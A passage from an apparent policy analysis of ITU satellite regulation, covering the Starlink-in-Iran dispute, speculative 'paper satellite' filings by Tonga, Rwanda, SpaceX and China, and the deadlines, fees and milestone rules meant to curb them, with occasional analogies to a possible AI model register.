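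ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic of Iran* collects the Board's decisions up to March 2026. Iran directed its complaint mainly at Norway because Norway was the notifying administration for the relevant satellite filings. The United States was named as an associated administration. A state that files for a company's satellites takes on duties towards other states, including a duty under Resolution 22 to limit terminals to authorised territory "to the extent practicable".

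Iran first had to show that there was a problem. At the Board's second meeting on the case, Iran supplied measurements showing that a terminal in the country could reach the internet through a foreign connection point. It later explained that people had imported terminals illegally and were using subscriptions registered to addresses abroad. By the third meeting, the Board was satisfied that Starlink could tell when a terminal was transmitting from Iran. The Board asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled immediately, and said that banning such use in the customer contract was not enough.

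Norway and the United States replied that Starlink already restricted where people could buy and use terminals, and the United States added that an operator could not practicably check the location of every terminal. SpaceX disabled the individual terminals that Iran identified. The Board was not persuaded that this was all the company could do, because users in Iran received a warning message in English and Persian, which suggested that the system was checking their location. Public reports also indicated that SpaceX had cut off unauthorised terminals across whole areas of other countries.

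The legal disagreement was about how much Resolution 22 requires. Under the resolution, the country where the terminals are located must do what it can to stop them, and the notifying administration must cooperate as fully as possible. Iran said it could not find every small, portable terminal in a large and mountainous country, but gave few details of its attempts. The Board accepted that the operator had no general duty to track terminals or exclude a country from its coverage. But once a state had reported unauthorised transmissions, the operator and the notifying administration had to act, even if the state could not locate the terminals. In 2025 the Board described this as an "implied requirement" to use any means available.

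Norway had an arguable case. Resolution 22 does not mention locating terminals or disabling them remotely, and a government may reasonably hesitate to impose on a company a duty that an international body has read into the text. By the Board's hundredth meeting, Norway was unwilling to enforce the earlier decisions without an explicit requirement. The Board answered that Norway's reading would defeat the resolution's purpose, since no country could find every terminal. It also noted that Starlink had recently located and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one area. In a trade-press headline, de Selding (2026) contrasted Iran's two years of failure with Uganda, where illegal terminals were switched off within 24 hours. Iran's request was technically possible, at least on a large scale.

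The Board also had trouble deciding who was responsible. It had repeatedly urged the United States, as an associated administration, to act, but at its hundredth meeting it concluded that an associated administration has no obligations under the Regulations. At the next meeting it based its request instead on the United States' role as the notifying administration for other satellite systems that support Starlink.

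Meanwhile the dispute had become more openly political. According to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), Iran's representative Bahraini wrote to the ITU that "terrorist groups" had used Starlink terminals to coordinate sabotage during recent protests. He asked the ITU and the Board to take immediate steps to stop the transmissions.

In March 2026 the Board found that Norway's actions did not comply with Resolution 22, Article 18 or a related resolution on satellite communications. It also found that a notifying administration's failure to comply with Resolution 22 did not give the Board authority to suspend a satellite system's frequency assignments. The United States objected that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board relied on a clause of the ITU Constitution that lets it consider matters the Rules of Procedure cannot resolve, and strongly urged both governments to have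 the terminals disabled.

Iran asked again for a suspension in July. According to ITU, neither Norway nor the United States replied, and the Board repeated its March conclusions. At the same meeting, the Board ordered the removal of a Chinese satellite network from the Master Register because China had not answered questions about whether the network was still in use. The Regulations provide for cancellation when such questions go unanswered. They contain no such penalty for the breach that the Board had found in Norway's case, and Norway's entries remained unchanged.

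The Board's strongest measure was to have the Bureau publish a web page on the dispute in 2025, despite concerns from Norway and the United States. On 4 October 2026, Iran's foreign ministry summoned the Norwegian ambassador. *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes an official who cited the Board's decisions as proof that Norway had to act. According to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026), the official said that Norway had taken no effective action despite repeated requests.

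A Starlink terminal is more like a deployed AI model than a radio mast is. In both cases, a company in one country serves people in another, can often tell where they are, and can cut them off remotely. If an AI register made one government answerable for each deployed model, other governments would know where to complain, but the answerable government could still refuse to act. In radio, states could give the Board a power of suspension through a world radiocommunication conference. The Board plans to report its difficulties with Resolution 22 to the next conference, in 2027, where Norway, the United States and Iran will each have a vote.

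## Speculative filings and paper satellites

Priority depends on the filing date, so a government can take a place in the queue before anyone has built a satellite. Some governments and companies have done this for satellites they had little prospect of launching. These are called paper satellites because they exist only as ITU filings.

### Why over-filing pays

A speculative filing makes financial sense whenever

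p × V > C

where p is the probability that the filer will use the place or find someone else to take it, V is what the place would then be worth, and C is the cost of filing and of keeping the filing alive.

For a long time, the cost of a filing, C, was little more than the engineers' time. *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space* (Galeriu, 2018) reports that ITU processed filings free of charge until 1999. By 2017, its fees ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of euros. The value of a successful filing, V, could be far larger. In the 1990s, leases of Tonga's orbital positions brought in $2 million a year. If a filer pays €50,000 and hopes for one year of such a lease, the filing is worthwhile at any probability of success above about 2.5 per cent, treating a euro as a dollar. At ten times the fee, it would still be worthwhile at any probability above about 25 per cent.

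These figures are rough because the fees and the lease price come from different decades, and nobody has published a comparable price for a place in low orbit. Still, a filer can drop the project at any time and lose only what it has spent, whereas one that waits must also coordinate with every government that files in the meantime. Operators who expect their rivals to file therefore have more reason to file first, and for more satellites. Robert Jones, then Director of the Bureau, called over-filing "completely economically rational" in ITU's *Scrambling for Space in Space* (2002). An AI register would create this incentive only if registering early gave some advantage over registering later.

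Critics use the term "paper satellite" for several kinds of conduct. Fraud, the only kind that is dishonest by definition, means telling the Bureau something false, for example that a satellite is operating when it does not exist. Hoarding means filing for more than the filer expects to use, in order to resell the surplus or keep others out. A serious operator may also file for more than it will probably launch, which is prudent when it does not yet know which design or frequencies will work out. Using a convenient state means having a foreign government file for a company because the terms suit the company, whose project may be real. One filing can involve several of these.

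Some paper satellites begin as honest filings. Falle, Wright and colleagues point out in *One million (paper) satellites* that projects can lose their funding or political support, or run into engineering trouble. The filing can then outlast the project.

### Tonga's orbital positions

An American businessman set up a company, Tongasat, to handle Tonga's satellite positions. It filed for positions in geostationary orbit and leased them to foreign operators. Falle and colleagues date the business to the 1980s and 1990s. According to Galeriu, Tonga filed for 16 positions in 1990 with no realistic plan to launch its own satellites, and obtained six the following year. Tongasat leased positions to Unicorn, a Colorado company, and auctioned the rest for $2 million a year.

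Intelsat, then an intergovernmental satellite operator, complained that this was financial speculation and broke the Radio Regulations. Colombia said that Tonga was claiming a resource to which all countries should have equitable access. Rimsat, which had leased a position from Tongasat, accused Colombia of anticompetitive behaviour. Indonesia denied trying to interfere with a satellite in one of the leased positions. The world radiocommunication conference of 1995 took up the issue but only had ITU staff review the procedures and report by 1997. Galeriu knows of no penalty for Tongasat.

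Tonga hoarded orbital positions, applying for 16 so that it could rent them out. This was not fraud, because Tonga never denied that it planned to lease or sell them. Tonga was also a convenient state for the American behind the company. In its defence, foreign operators did put satellites into leased positions, and a country without rockets had few other ways to benefit from an orbit that richer states were filling up.

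### The backlog of the 1990s

Other governments also filed for positions well before they could use them, either to reserve them for later or to lease them out. In September 2002, the ITU had 1,200 satellite networks awaiting coordination and was receiving 400 to 500 new requests a year, so the backlog equaled about two and a half to three years of new filings. Jones said that the Bureau could not clear it in any reasonable time without more resources.

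ITU did not say how many of the 1,200 networks were paper satellites. Demand for satellite services had grown steadily for about 15 years, so some of the filings in the queue must have been for real projects. But the Bureau had to process speculative filings the same way as real ones, and operators with satellites under construction had to wait behind both.

### Iran's disputed satellites

Fraud is hard to establish because ITU has been reluctant to question a government's word. Galeriu describes two Iranian geostationary networks, Zohreh-1 at 34 degrees east and Zohreh-2 at 26 degrees east. ITU had no proof that Iran had launched a satellite for either network by its deadline.

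Iran stated that the Zohreh-2 frequencies were in use. The Board suspected that a series of other satellites had operated at the position, making it appear that Zohreh-2 was there. France, which was next in line, argued that Iran had lost its place. The Board decided not to contest a sovereign state's statement or examine the question of leasing, and it left the network in the Master Register. France, Iran and Saudi Arabia then needed another two years to coordinate their frequencies.

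Zohreh-1 lost its entry in 2012. The Board reasoned that Iran had suspended operation for more than two years, so the Board did not have to rule on whether the satellite had ever operated. Of the cases here, Iran's comes closest to fraud, but the Board did not find that fraud had occurred.

### Rwanda and Cinnamon-937

On 21 September 2021, ITU received a filing from Rwanda for a constellation called Cinnamon-937. The notes to the filing, quoted in Fourmilab's *Rwanda Files to Operate 327,320 Satellite Constellation* (2021), describe 27 orbital shells, each a set of orbits at the same angle to the equator, and give a total of 327,320 satellites. That total is probably a mistake, because the 26 shells other than the one above the equator have 12,960 satellites each, or 336,960 together. Falle and colleagues use 337,320.

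Rwanda had made an earlier, unsuccessful filing in August 2021 under the name Marvel Space Communications (Space in Africa, *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites*, 2021). Francis Ngabo, head of the Rwanda Space Agency, told The New Times that filings were essential to "secure the possibility of future satellite launches". His colleague Joseph Abakunda said the filing showed Rwanda could compete globally as a regulator, according to Space Intel Report. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell suspected a ploy to stop Americans from owning all of low orbit.

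Media reports linked the filing to E-Space, the company of Greg Wyler, who had earlier founded the satellite operators O3b and OneWeb. Rwanda had been a modest early investor in OneWeb, according to Advanced Television's *Wyler sticks to 100,000 satellite plan* (2022), which may explain why Wyler went there. In June 2023 France filed for another 116,640 E-Space satellites. The trade press concluded that the Rwandan plan had been abandoned, but E-Space replied that the French filing was in addition to the Rwandan one, and Advanced Television published a correction in *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023).

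E-Space launched three demonstration satellites in May 2022, and Forrester (2024) reports in *Wyler's E-Space craft launched* that another went up in November 2024, under the Rwandan flag. The Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority's *License for Usage of Radio Frequency Spectrum Resource* allows the company's local subsidiary to offer satellite services in Rwanda during 2026, but this national licence does not mention Cinnamon. In January 2026, Hill found in *Weekly Wrap* that none of the Cinnamon satellites had reached orbit.

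Nothing in the record suggests fraud, and E-Space is evidently a real company. But Cinnamon-937 is about 36 times the size of the Starlink fleet that Hill counted in orbit. That is far more than a prudent margin for changes in design or funding, so the number, at least, is better described as hoarding. Rwanda also looks like a convenient state, although Falle and colleagues expressly do not accuse it of bad faith and note that ITU's accessible procedures give such countries a way into the space industry. The seven years from the filing date end in September 2028.

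Falle and colleagues found filings made between 2017 and 2022 for more than 300 constellations, totaling over a million satellites. They used the ITU's database of filings as received, left out constellations of fewer than ten satellites, and tried to exclude repeat filings for the same constellation. One constellation, Cinnamon-937, accounts for about a third of the satellites, which makes the total less representative than it sounds.

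### SpaceX files through Tonga

In October 2023 Tonga filed for ESIAFI II, a network of 29,988 satellites in 288 orbital planes, on behalf of SpaceX. The network would operate in the W-band, at 75 to 110 gigahertz. De Selding, in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*, believed that SpaceX had not used Tonga before. *SpaceX applies for 29,988 new satellites* (Forrester, 2023) reports that the filing went through Tonga's own satellite company. Kan (2023) noticed in *Starlink Upgrade Incoming?* that the ITU's public website at first named only Tonga, not SpaceX.

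The filing probably did not mean another 30,000 satellites. De Selding (2023), in *FCC’s approval of 7,500 Starlink Gen 2 satellites is no free pass*, had reported in April that SpaceX's second-generation Starlink system was on file at ITU with the same number of satellites and planes as ESIAFI II, at nearly the same altitudes. Kan thought SpaceX might want more spectrum for a later upgrade. If so, ESIAFI II was a second claim to frequencies for much the same fleet, and adding the two filings together would count most of the satellites twice.

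SpaceX over-files out of prudence, and it builds at least a large part of what it files for. Hill counted around 9,357 Starlink satellites in orbit in January 2026, 2,300 of which SpaceX had launched in the previous year. Hill also thinks SpaceX has filed for thousands of satellites it may never need, so some hoarding is possible.

Tonga's filing for SpaceX is also a clear case of a company filing through a convenient state. SpaceX had already filed through the United States, Norway and Germany, and OneWeb through the United Kingdom, France and Mexico. Papua New Guinea filed for the American company Omnispace, and Solomon Islands for the Australian company Fleet Space. Falle and colleagues compare this to shipping, where owners register vessels in countries with light regulation and lax enforcement. Governments differ in how much they charge for an ITU filing, how closely they examine it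 and how much they disclose about the company behind it, so a company can choose the government whose terms suit it. The filing state also takes on duties to other governments, as Norway did for Starlink, and it is hard to see how Tonga would enforce them against SpaceX.

An ITU filing is not permission to launch. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, had approved only 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites by the time the full system was on file at ITU, and it doubled that number in January 2026. News reports often mix ITU figures with FCC figures, which do not belong in a total of ITU filings. SpaceX's application of 30 January 2026 to operate a million data centres in orbit, for example, went to the FCC, as Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2026) records. The FCC granted it, and by December opponents were looking for ways to overturn the decision, according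 to Pultarova (2026), in *Pollution and collision risks*. A policy paper described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026) puts the number of satellites proposed to the FCC at more than 1.7 million.

### CTC-1 and CTC-2

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites, most of them in two networks, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. SpaceNews' *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* takes these figures from documents in ITU's database, which lists the networks as CHN2025-79441 and CHN2025-79398. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, gives the same numbers from ITU's records.

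The Institute of Radio Spectrum Utilization and Technological Innovation filed for two satellite networks, CTC-1 and CTC-2, each with 3,660 orbital planes. The filings together cover 193,428 satellites, but because the two systems are the same size, they could be two versions of one plan. CTC-1 came with a coordination request, while CTC-2 had only reached advance publication. According to Hill, the institute came into legal existence on 30 December, one day after the two applications.

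*The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) argues that the scale alone rules out a near-term plan to deploy. Production figures support this. In August 2026 China was aiming to build 7,360 satellites a year, according to *China steps up challenge to Starlink* (Chang and Yu, 2026). At that rate, the two networks would take 26 years even if Chinese factories built nothing else, but ITU's deadlines allow about 14. Qianfan, one of the two big constellations China is already building, had 201 satellites in orbit in June, according to *Starlink rival Qianfan hits satellite milestone* (Xin, 2026). It is supposed to have about 15,000 by 2030.

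China says it followed the rules. Its national radio regulation centre described filing as a routine step that operators must complete two to seven years before launch, according to Altagrove. Chinese news outlets called the filings lawful and said they were not a final deployment plan, according to China in Space's *Chinese News Outlets Say Giant Constellation Filing Is Lawful*. This is a fair defence against a charge of fraud but a weak one against a charge of hoarding, because a state reserving spectrum without a firm plan to use it could say exactly the same. China also filed for its own institute rather than through a convenient state.

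In June 2026, *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) reported a figure that is more likely a running total of China's filings than another, even larger filing. CGTN reports that China had filed for more than 51,300 satellites by August 2024, and adding CTC-1 and CTC-2 brings that to about 244,700. *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (TechNews, 2026) also treats 244,000 as the sum of China's filings, and compares it with the 1,300 to 1,900 satellites China had in orbit.

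The argument continued in September, when *China pretende lanzar cerca de 200.000 satélites mientras EE.UU. denuncia comportamientos atípicos* (Baranda, 2026) reported that experts doubted China could deploy the satellites and that the United States was complaining of atypical behaviour. Other governments may not yet have had a formal chance to respond. If the Bureau still takes 14 months, as it did in February 2026, it will publish the coordination request for CTC-1 in about February 2027.

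### Large filings that became real

Within a few months in 2015, the ITU received large filings for OneWeb, SpaceX, Thales Alenia Space, Telesat and KleoConnect. Falle and colleagues list them as possible over-filing. By July 2023, however, SpaceX had about 4,500 Starlink satellites in orbit and OneWeb had 630, so an official who had dismissed all five filings as unrealistic would have been wrong about at least two.

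Serious operators have good reasons to file early and for more satellites than they may need. A constellation takes years to finance, build and launch, and coordination can take years more. If an operator files for a small system and later needs a larger one, the extra satellites may have to go to the back of the queue. SpaceX, for example, first filed for about 12,000 Starlink satellites and later raised the number to about 42,000.

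This justifies filing early more than it justifies filing for any number of satellites. A state can allow for growth without claiming more satellites than its factories could build before the deadline. But launch capacity can change greatly in 14 years, and the Bureau has no test for whether a plan is too ambitious. A real plan and a hoarder's plan can contain the same technical data when they are filed, and the evidence that would distinguish them, such as satellites in orbit, may not exist for years.

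### The cost to later filers

The harm from a paper satellite comes from the work and delay that coordination involves. The satellite does not transmit, so it interferes with nobody, and its owner has no veto over later filers.

The later filer's engineers have to calculate interference to and from a system that may change or never be built. They may reduce their own satellites' power or move them to accommodate it. If the later filer instead enters the Register despite an objection, its duty to eliminate interference has no effect while the earlier network exists only on paper, but it has to invest without knowing whether the other satellites will be launched.

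That uncertainty can last for years. According to Galeriu, a geostationary position can stay blocked for seven years without a satellite, about half of a satellite's average working life. Hill puts the limit for constellations at 14 years, because an operator could launch its first satellite in the seventh year and then take seven more to complete the system.

Paper satellites also take up the Bureau's time, but they are not the only reason for its current delays. De Selding reported in *ITU says satellite fillings now processed in 2 months or less* that the Bureau once halved its processing time, to two months or less, while the number of filings was rising. The official in charge complained at the time that too many filings lacked basic information.

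Splitting a constellation across several filings makes the Bureau's work harder still. Falle and colleagues report about 22 ITU filings for SpaceX's second-generation Starlink system. The Bureau has to check that constellations in low orbit keep their combined signal within limits that protect geostationary satellites. ITU found that some operators split their filings because the whole constellation would have exceeded those limits in a single filing. It advised against the practice but, as of 2023, had not prohibited it. If an AI register applied only above a certain amount of training compute, developers would have a similar reason to declare one large training run as several small ones.

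## Deadlines, due diligence, fees and cancellation

A speculative filing is profitable when p × V exceeds C, so a rule can discourage it by raising its cost or by shortening how long it holds a place. ITU's member states have debated both approaches since the 1990s. They never adopted the charges that would have hurt speculators most, and relied mainly on deadlines, which let paper satellites hold a place for years before removing them.

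### The seven-year limit

Under No. 11.44 of ITU's Regulations, a state has seven years to bring a satellite assignment into use. The period starts when the Bureau receives the complete coordination request or, if the network needs no coordination, the information for advance publication. If the state misses the deadline, the Bureau must cancel the assignment, after at least three months' warning. The Bureau also sends general reminders, such as ITU's *Application of Nos. 11.44/11.44.1 of the Radio Regulations* (2024), a June circular about networks whose seven years would end between January and June 2025.

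The seven-year limit affects a serious operator only if its project runs late, and a speculator has until the seventh year to find someone to rent the orbital position. A state can also file again for the same position before its first filing expires. It then has to coordinate with anyone who filed in the meantime, but if nobody did, it can hold the position for up to another seven years.

The limit's main advantage is that nobody has to prove bad faith. The Bureau only needs to check when it received the filing and whether the satellite has been confirmed as operating, so it can remove a fraudulent filing in the same way as one from a bankrupt operator. An AI register could likewise let the declaration of a training run lapse if the run never started, although the limit should probably be months rather than years.

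### Proof of a contract

In 1997 a world radiocommunication conference tried to identify paper satellites by requiring evidence of a real project. The requirement, now in Resolution 49, is known as administrative due diligence. According to ITU (1998), filers had to disclose the satellite's manufacturer and operator, the number of satellites ordered, the launch company, and the delivery and launch dates in the contracts. A filer that missed the deadline lost the right to extra time. Its network also left the queue, and other states no longer had to take it into account.

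*Administrative due diligence* (Vo 2022), a training presentation by a member of the Bureau's staff, explains how the procedure worked after a 2019 revision. For an ordinary satellite network, the information was due no later than 30 days after the end of the seven-year period. For additions to the satellite plans, the period was eight years. If the Bureau had not received the information six months before the deadline, it sent a reminder. It asked for any missing details, published complete submissions, and cancelled networks whose administrations sent nothing.

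The form costs almost nothing to fill in, but an honest filer can complete it only after contracting for a satellite. This should stop a speculator with no satellite, but the information isn't due until the satellite should already be in orbit, so a speculator can occupy a place for seven years and then let the filing lapse. Vo describes a check for completeness but no inspection of the contracts.

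Five years after the conference adopted the due diligence requirement, ITU still had 1,200 satellite networks awaiting coordination. The requirement had not solved the problem, although the queue might have been longer without it.

### The refundable deposit

The same conference considered "financial due diligence", which would have charged filers much more. ITU's account describes three proposals: an annual charge during coordination, an annual charge for as long as a network stayed in the Master Register, and a deposit, all or part of which the filer would get back once its satellite entered service. Supporters of the deposit expected that administrations would hold back a request until the operator had the money ready, and that operators would examine their plans more carefully before paying.

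A deposit has an advantage over a fee because it costs a speculator more than it costs a serious operator. Suppose the deposit is €1 million, refunded in full on launch. An operator with a 90 per cent chance of launching expects to lose €100,000, while a speculator with a 5 per cent chance expects to lose €950,000. A €50,000 fee would cost both the same.

The objection to a refundable deposit is that it still ties up money. At 5 per cent interest, leaving €1 million with ITU for seven years would cost the depositor about €407,000 in lost interest. A large operator could absorb that, but a poor country planning its first satellite might not be able to. Supporters wanted a deposit high enough to discourage paper satellites without deterring genuine ones, but no single amount would have done that for every filer.

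The 1997 conference debated the deposit heatedly and postponed it. Several delegations doubted that a radio conference had the authority to impose such charges without permission from a plenipotentiary conference, ITU's highest body, and others wanted to see first how well administrative due diligence worked. The question went to the 1998 plenipotentiary conference in Minneapolis, which could have authorised a later radio conference to act, but states have never introduced the deposit.

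### Fees and unpaid invoices

In 1998 the member states on the ITU Council agreed that filers should pay the full cost of processing certain satellite filings. Council Decision 482 now sets the fees, which depend on the type and complexity of the filing, and gives each member state one free filing a year. An administration has six months to pay an invoice. If it still hasn't paid after a reminder, the Bureau cancels the publication and the filing loses its place in the queue.

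Cancellation for non-payment removes projects that nobody values enough to pay for. Like the seven-year limit, it doesn't require the Bureau to judge anyone's intentions. It does little to deter a speculator who expects to make more than the fee, because the fee is based on the cost of processing rather than the value of a place in orbit. If China paid €50,000 for a network of 96,714 satellites, the fee would be about €0.52 per satellite.

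### Ninety days in one position

A deadline for bringing an assignment into use means little unless the rules define "use". Until 2012 the Regulations did not state how long a satellite had to stay in a position, which is partly why ITU struggled to deal with the series of satellites at Iran's Zohreh-2 position. Under a rule set by the 2012 conference, a geostationary satellite that can transmit or receive on the filed frequencies must stay in the filed position for 90 consecutive days, and the administration must report this within 30 days of the end of that period.

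An operator can meet the rule with a borrowed satellite and then move it elsewhere. A state may suspend a recorded assignment for up to three years, after which it has to bring a satellite back for another 90 days. If each move took 30 days, one satellite could spend 90 days at each of nine positions and return to the first within three years of leaving it. This is an upper limit, since every move uses fuel and the satellite would need equipment for the frequencies filed at each position.

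Resolution 40, adopted in 2015, addresses this practice by requiring disclosure. When an administration reports that it has brought a geostationary assignment into use, it must state whether the same satellite was used for this purpose at another position in the previous three years. If so, it must give the earlier position, the networks involved and the date the satellite left. The Bureau publishes the answers.

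The resolution does not forbid operators to move satellites between positions. A ban would have blocked legitimate moves, such as those made to replace a failed satellite or to keep a service going until a new one is ready. Disclosure gives other governments a reason to ask questions, but its effect is hard to measure because operators leave no record when they decide against a suspicious move.

Some states now plan to use a stand-in satellite to bring their frequencies into use. Oman arranged for a satellite called OG-2 to do this by 13 December 2025, in what ITU calls a replacement mission. OG-2 was to ride to geostationary orbit on a transfer vehicle, a small spacecraft that carries others to their final orbits.

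### One satellite for a whole constellation

The rule that one satellite brings an assignment into use makes sense in geostationary orbit, where a network usually consists of one satellite, but it was far too generous for constellations. According to *A milestone approach for NGSO systems* (Zhang, 2022), a single satellite in one of the filed orbital planes was enough to bring an entire non-geostationary system into use. An operator could launch one satellite within the seven years and keep a recorded claim for a system of thousands.

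The 2019 conference adopted Resolution 35 to fix this. One satellite is still enough to meet the seven-year limit. After that, the operator must deploy 10 per cent of the filed constellation within two years, 50 per cent within five and all of it within seven, which is 14 years after the filing. For systems whose seven years had ended before 2021, the milestone periods began on 1 January 2021.

Missing a milestone reduces an entry but does not cancel it, and the entry keeps its original date. An operator with less than 10 per cent of its planned satellites in orbit at the first milestone may keep at most ten times the number it has deployed. At the second milestone the limit is twice the number deployed, and at the third it is the number deployed. The Bureau rounds the 10 and 50 per cent requirements down to a whole satellite. The administration reports the number deployed within 30 days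 of each milestone. If it has fallen short, it must submit a reduced version of its filing within 90 days of the milestone.

China's CTC-1 filing shows how long this takes. The dates below are counted from 29 December 2025 and assume that Resolution 35 covers the network's frequencies.

| Stage | Deadline | Satellites required | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing into use | 29 December 2032 | 1 | The Bureau cancels the entry. |
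| First milestone | 29 December 2034 | 9,671 | The entry shrinks to ten times the number deployed. |
| Second milestone | 29 December 2037 | 48,357 | The entry shrinks to twice the number deployed. |
| Third milestone | 29 December 2039 | 96,714 | The entry shrinks to the number deployed. |

Suppose China has 5,000 of these satellites in orbit at the end of 2034. The entry shrinks from 96,714 to 50,000, so the second milestone falls to 25,000. If China has 20,000 by the end of 2037, the entry shrinks again, to 40,000. If 32,000 are in orbit at the end of 2039, China keeps an entry for 32,000.

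The first milestone would not be hard for China to meet. If its factories built the 7,360 satellites a year that it was aiming for in 2026, they could produce the required 9,671 in about 16 months. At that rate, the second milestone would take six and a half years and the third about 13, even if the factories built nothing else and no satellite needed replacing. Other operators will therefore have to plan around the full 96,714 for at least nine years unless China withdraws or reduces the filing.

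Resolution 35 also lets operators file for more satellites than they plan to launch. An operator that wants 1,000 satellites can file for 10,000, launch 1,000 by the first milestone and keep the other 9,000 in its filing for another three years. The filing then shrinks to 2,000 satellites, and two years later to the number the operator has launched. There is no penalty for the excess, so the only drawbacks of overfiling are higher fees and extra coordination work.

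The resolution applies only to certain services and frequency bands. The highest band that Zhang lists ends at 51.4 gigahertz, and Tonga's ESIAFI II network for SpaceX would operate well above that. So under the version of the rules that Zhang describes, one satellite could still bring the whole network into use, with no later milestones to meet.

An operator could still argue about whether a satellite was in its filed orbit, so the 2023 conference adopted Resolution 8 (ITU, 2024), which limits how far a constellation's satellites may be from their filed orbits. By 3 February 2026, the Bureau had received 46 submissions under the resolution and published 17 notices about them, according to ITU's minutes of the Board's March meeting.

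### Results at the first milestone

ITU publishes a table of the systems covered by Resolution 35. In the version dated 15 April 2025, 12 rows give a first-milestone result. Seven show the target as met and five show it as missed. The seven cover six systems, because OneWeb's British filing, L5, appears twice. Three of the 12 rows belong to the O3B family of filings.

| Filing | Filing state | Satellites in the entry | Reported as deployed | First milestone |
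|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5 (two rows) | United Kingdom | 2,692 | 279 | Met |
| STEAM-1 | Norway | 4,408 | 442 | Met |
| STEAM-2 | Norway | 1,312 | 133 | Met |
| MCSAT LEO | France | 774 | 77 | Met |
| O3B-A | United Kingdom | 24 | 2 | Met |
| O3B-B | United Kingdom | 24 | 2 | Met |
| O3B-C | United Kingdom | 40 | 4 | Missed |
| MCSAT-2 HEO | France | 48 | 4 | Missed |
| COMMSTELLATION | Canada | 118 | 1 | Missed |
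| 3ECOM-1 | Liechtenstein | 288 | 1 | Missed, special provision applied |
| 3ECOM-3 | Liechtenstein | 288 | 1 | Missed, special provision applied |

Most of the successful filers reported only slightly more satellites than the minimum. STEAM-1, one of Norway's filings for Starlink, needed 440 satellites, and Norway reported 442. SpaceX had about 4,500 satellites in orbit at roughly that time, so the reported figure cannot be the size of the fleet and shows only that Norway had declared enough satellites to pass.

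The table is weaker evidence that entries shrink as they should. O3B-C's 40 satellites are exactly ten times the four deployed, which suggests that the Bureau cut a larger entry to the permitted maximum. COMMSTELLATION, with one satellite in orbit, should have been cut to ten after missing its milestone on 1 January 2023, but more than two years later the table still listed it with 118. MCSAT-2 HEO is puzzling because four satellites would have been enough for an entry of 48, though perhaps one of them arrived late.

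One satellite can still preserve a filing for thousands. France's AST-NG-NC-QV filing covers 5,538 satellites and had one in orbit in April 2025. That was enough to meet the seven-year limit, and the first milestone was not due until August. The early results show that the milestones can distinguish operators that are building from those that are not. They do not yet show whether the rules lead governments to file for fewer satellites, and China's filings at the end of 2025 suggest that the rules do not deter the largest claims.

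### Extensions

A deadline works only if states cannot easily get more time. The Board may grant an extension in two situations: when an event the operator could not control, foresee or avoid makes the deadline impossible to meet (force majeure), or when the satellite misses its launch date because another satellite sharing the rocket is late.

The Board used to be generous with deadline extensions. It once gave Egypt three more years for a satellite the country had not yet ordered, after Egypt cited political and financial strain. According to SpaceNews, some people feared that the decision would undermine the coordination of orbital positions. Space Intel Report later wrote that the Board had given extensions freely but was becoming stricter. The Board had warned in 2021 that it would not let operators blame every delay on the pandemic.

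The Board's March 2026 agenda had nine items on extra time to bring satellite frequencies into use or back into use, and a tenth on Canada's request for more time to meet the first milestone for its MULTUS constellation. In July the Board considered five requests for more time and granted none, although it refused only one outright.

The refused request came from Australia, which wanted two more years for Optus 11, a communications satellite bound for 160 degrees east. Optus had ordered it in June 2020 for delivery in May 2023, but the manufacturer was running about four years late. *ITU denies Australia's request for satellite launch delay* (Forrester, 2026) reports that Airbus was building the satellite and that software problems with the design had affected at least nine others. Optus told ITU that it had considered a simpler satellite but found it would not be viable.

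The Board concluded that Optus had knowingly chosen a complex satellite based on new, unproven technology, so the delays were a risk it had accepted and not force majeure. The result is harsh for an operator that signed its contract about seven years before the first deadline and plainly did not have a paper satellite. But if the Board excused ordinary manufacturing delays, almost any late project would qualify, and the seven-year limit would have little effect.

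The Board accepted that the other four requests might qualify as force majeure but asked for more evidence. Thailand blamed a fault found in a satellite of the same design as its own. Italy cited a destroyed circuit-board factory, the war in Ukraine and a shortage of computer chips. Oman had lost time when one transfer vehicle failed and the company behind it could not give a new date. The Board asked why Oman's operator had chosen an unproven vehicle. Oman's deadline had passed in December 2025, but the Board kept its entry in the Master Register until at least the end of the October meeting, so a pending request can give a state months of extra time.

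The fourth case concerned the milestones for Liechtenstein's 3ECOM-1 constellation. In 2023 the Board had excused the constellation from the first milestone, partly because Liechtenstein presented a plan for meeting the second, due on 10 June 2026. de Selding's *ITU board wants more details before accepting deadline extension for Open Cosmos* identifies Open Cosmos as the company now behind the project. The company was negotiating a May 2026 launch of 24 satellites when the rocket it meant to use failed in January. It signed a contract for a different rocket on 12 June, two days after the deadline, and Liechtenstein asked for another year.

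The Board noticed that nobody had explained why the plan had changed since 2023. It suspended the milestone and asked for proof that the 24 satellites would have been ready. According to a headline on Space Intel Report's *ITU Radio Regulations Board* page after the October meeting, Open Cosmos received its extension but the regulators cut its constellation by half. The Board can therefore require concessions in return for extra time, which makes a request less attractive to an operator with no real launch plan.

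Another reported refusal is harder to confirm. In July 2026, SatNews (2026) reported that the Board had refused to give the American satellite company Globalstar more time for HIBLEO-X and HIBLEO-4, a network filed by France. Globalstar had blamed an earthquake that damaged a factory in L'Aquila, Italy, in April 2009. The Board reportedly answered that the company had not properly assessed the risks of its supplier's site. *ITU denies Globalstar request for extra time* (Forrester, 2026) gives much the same account but at one point attributes the decision to the FCC.

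ITU's records do not support the story. SatNews dates the decision to 10 July, a week after the Board's meeting closed, and neither the official summary of that meeting nor the agenda for the March meeting contains such a request. Globalstar may have received a refusal from some regulator, but these records give no reason to attribute it to the Board.

### Challenging an entry

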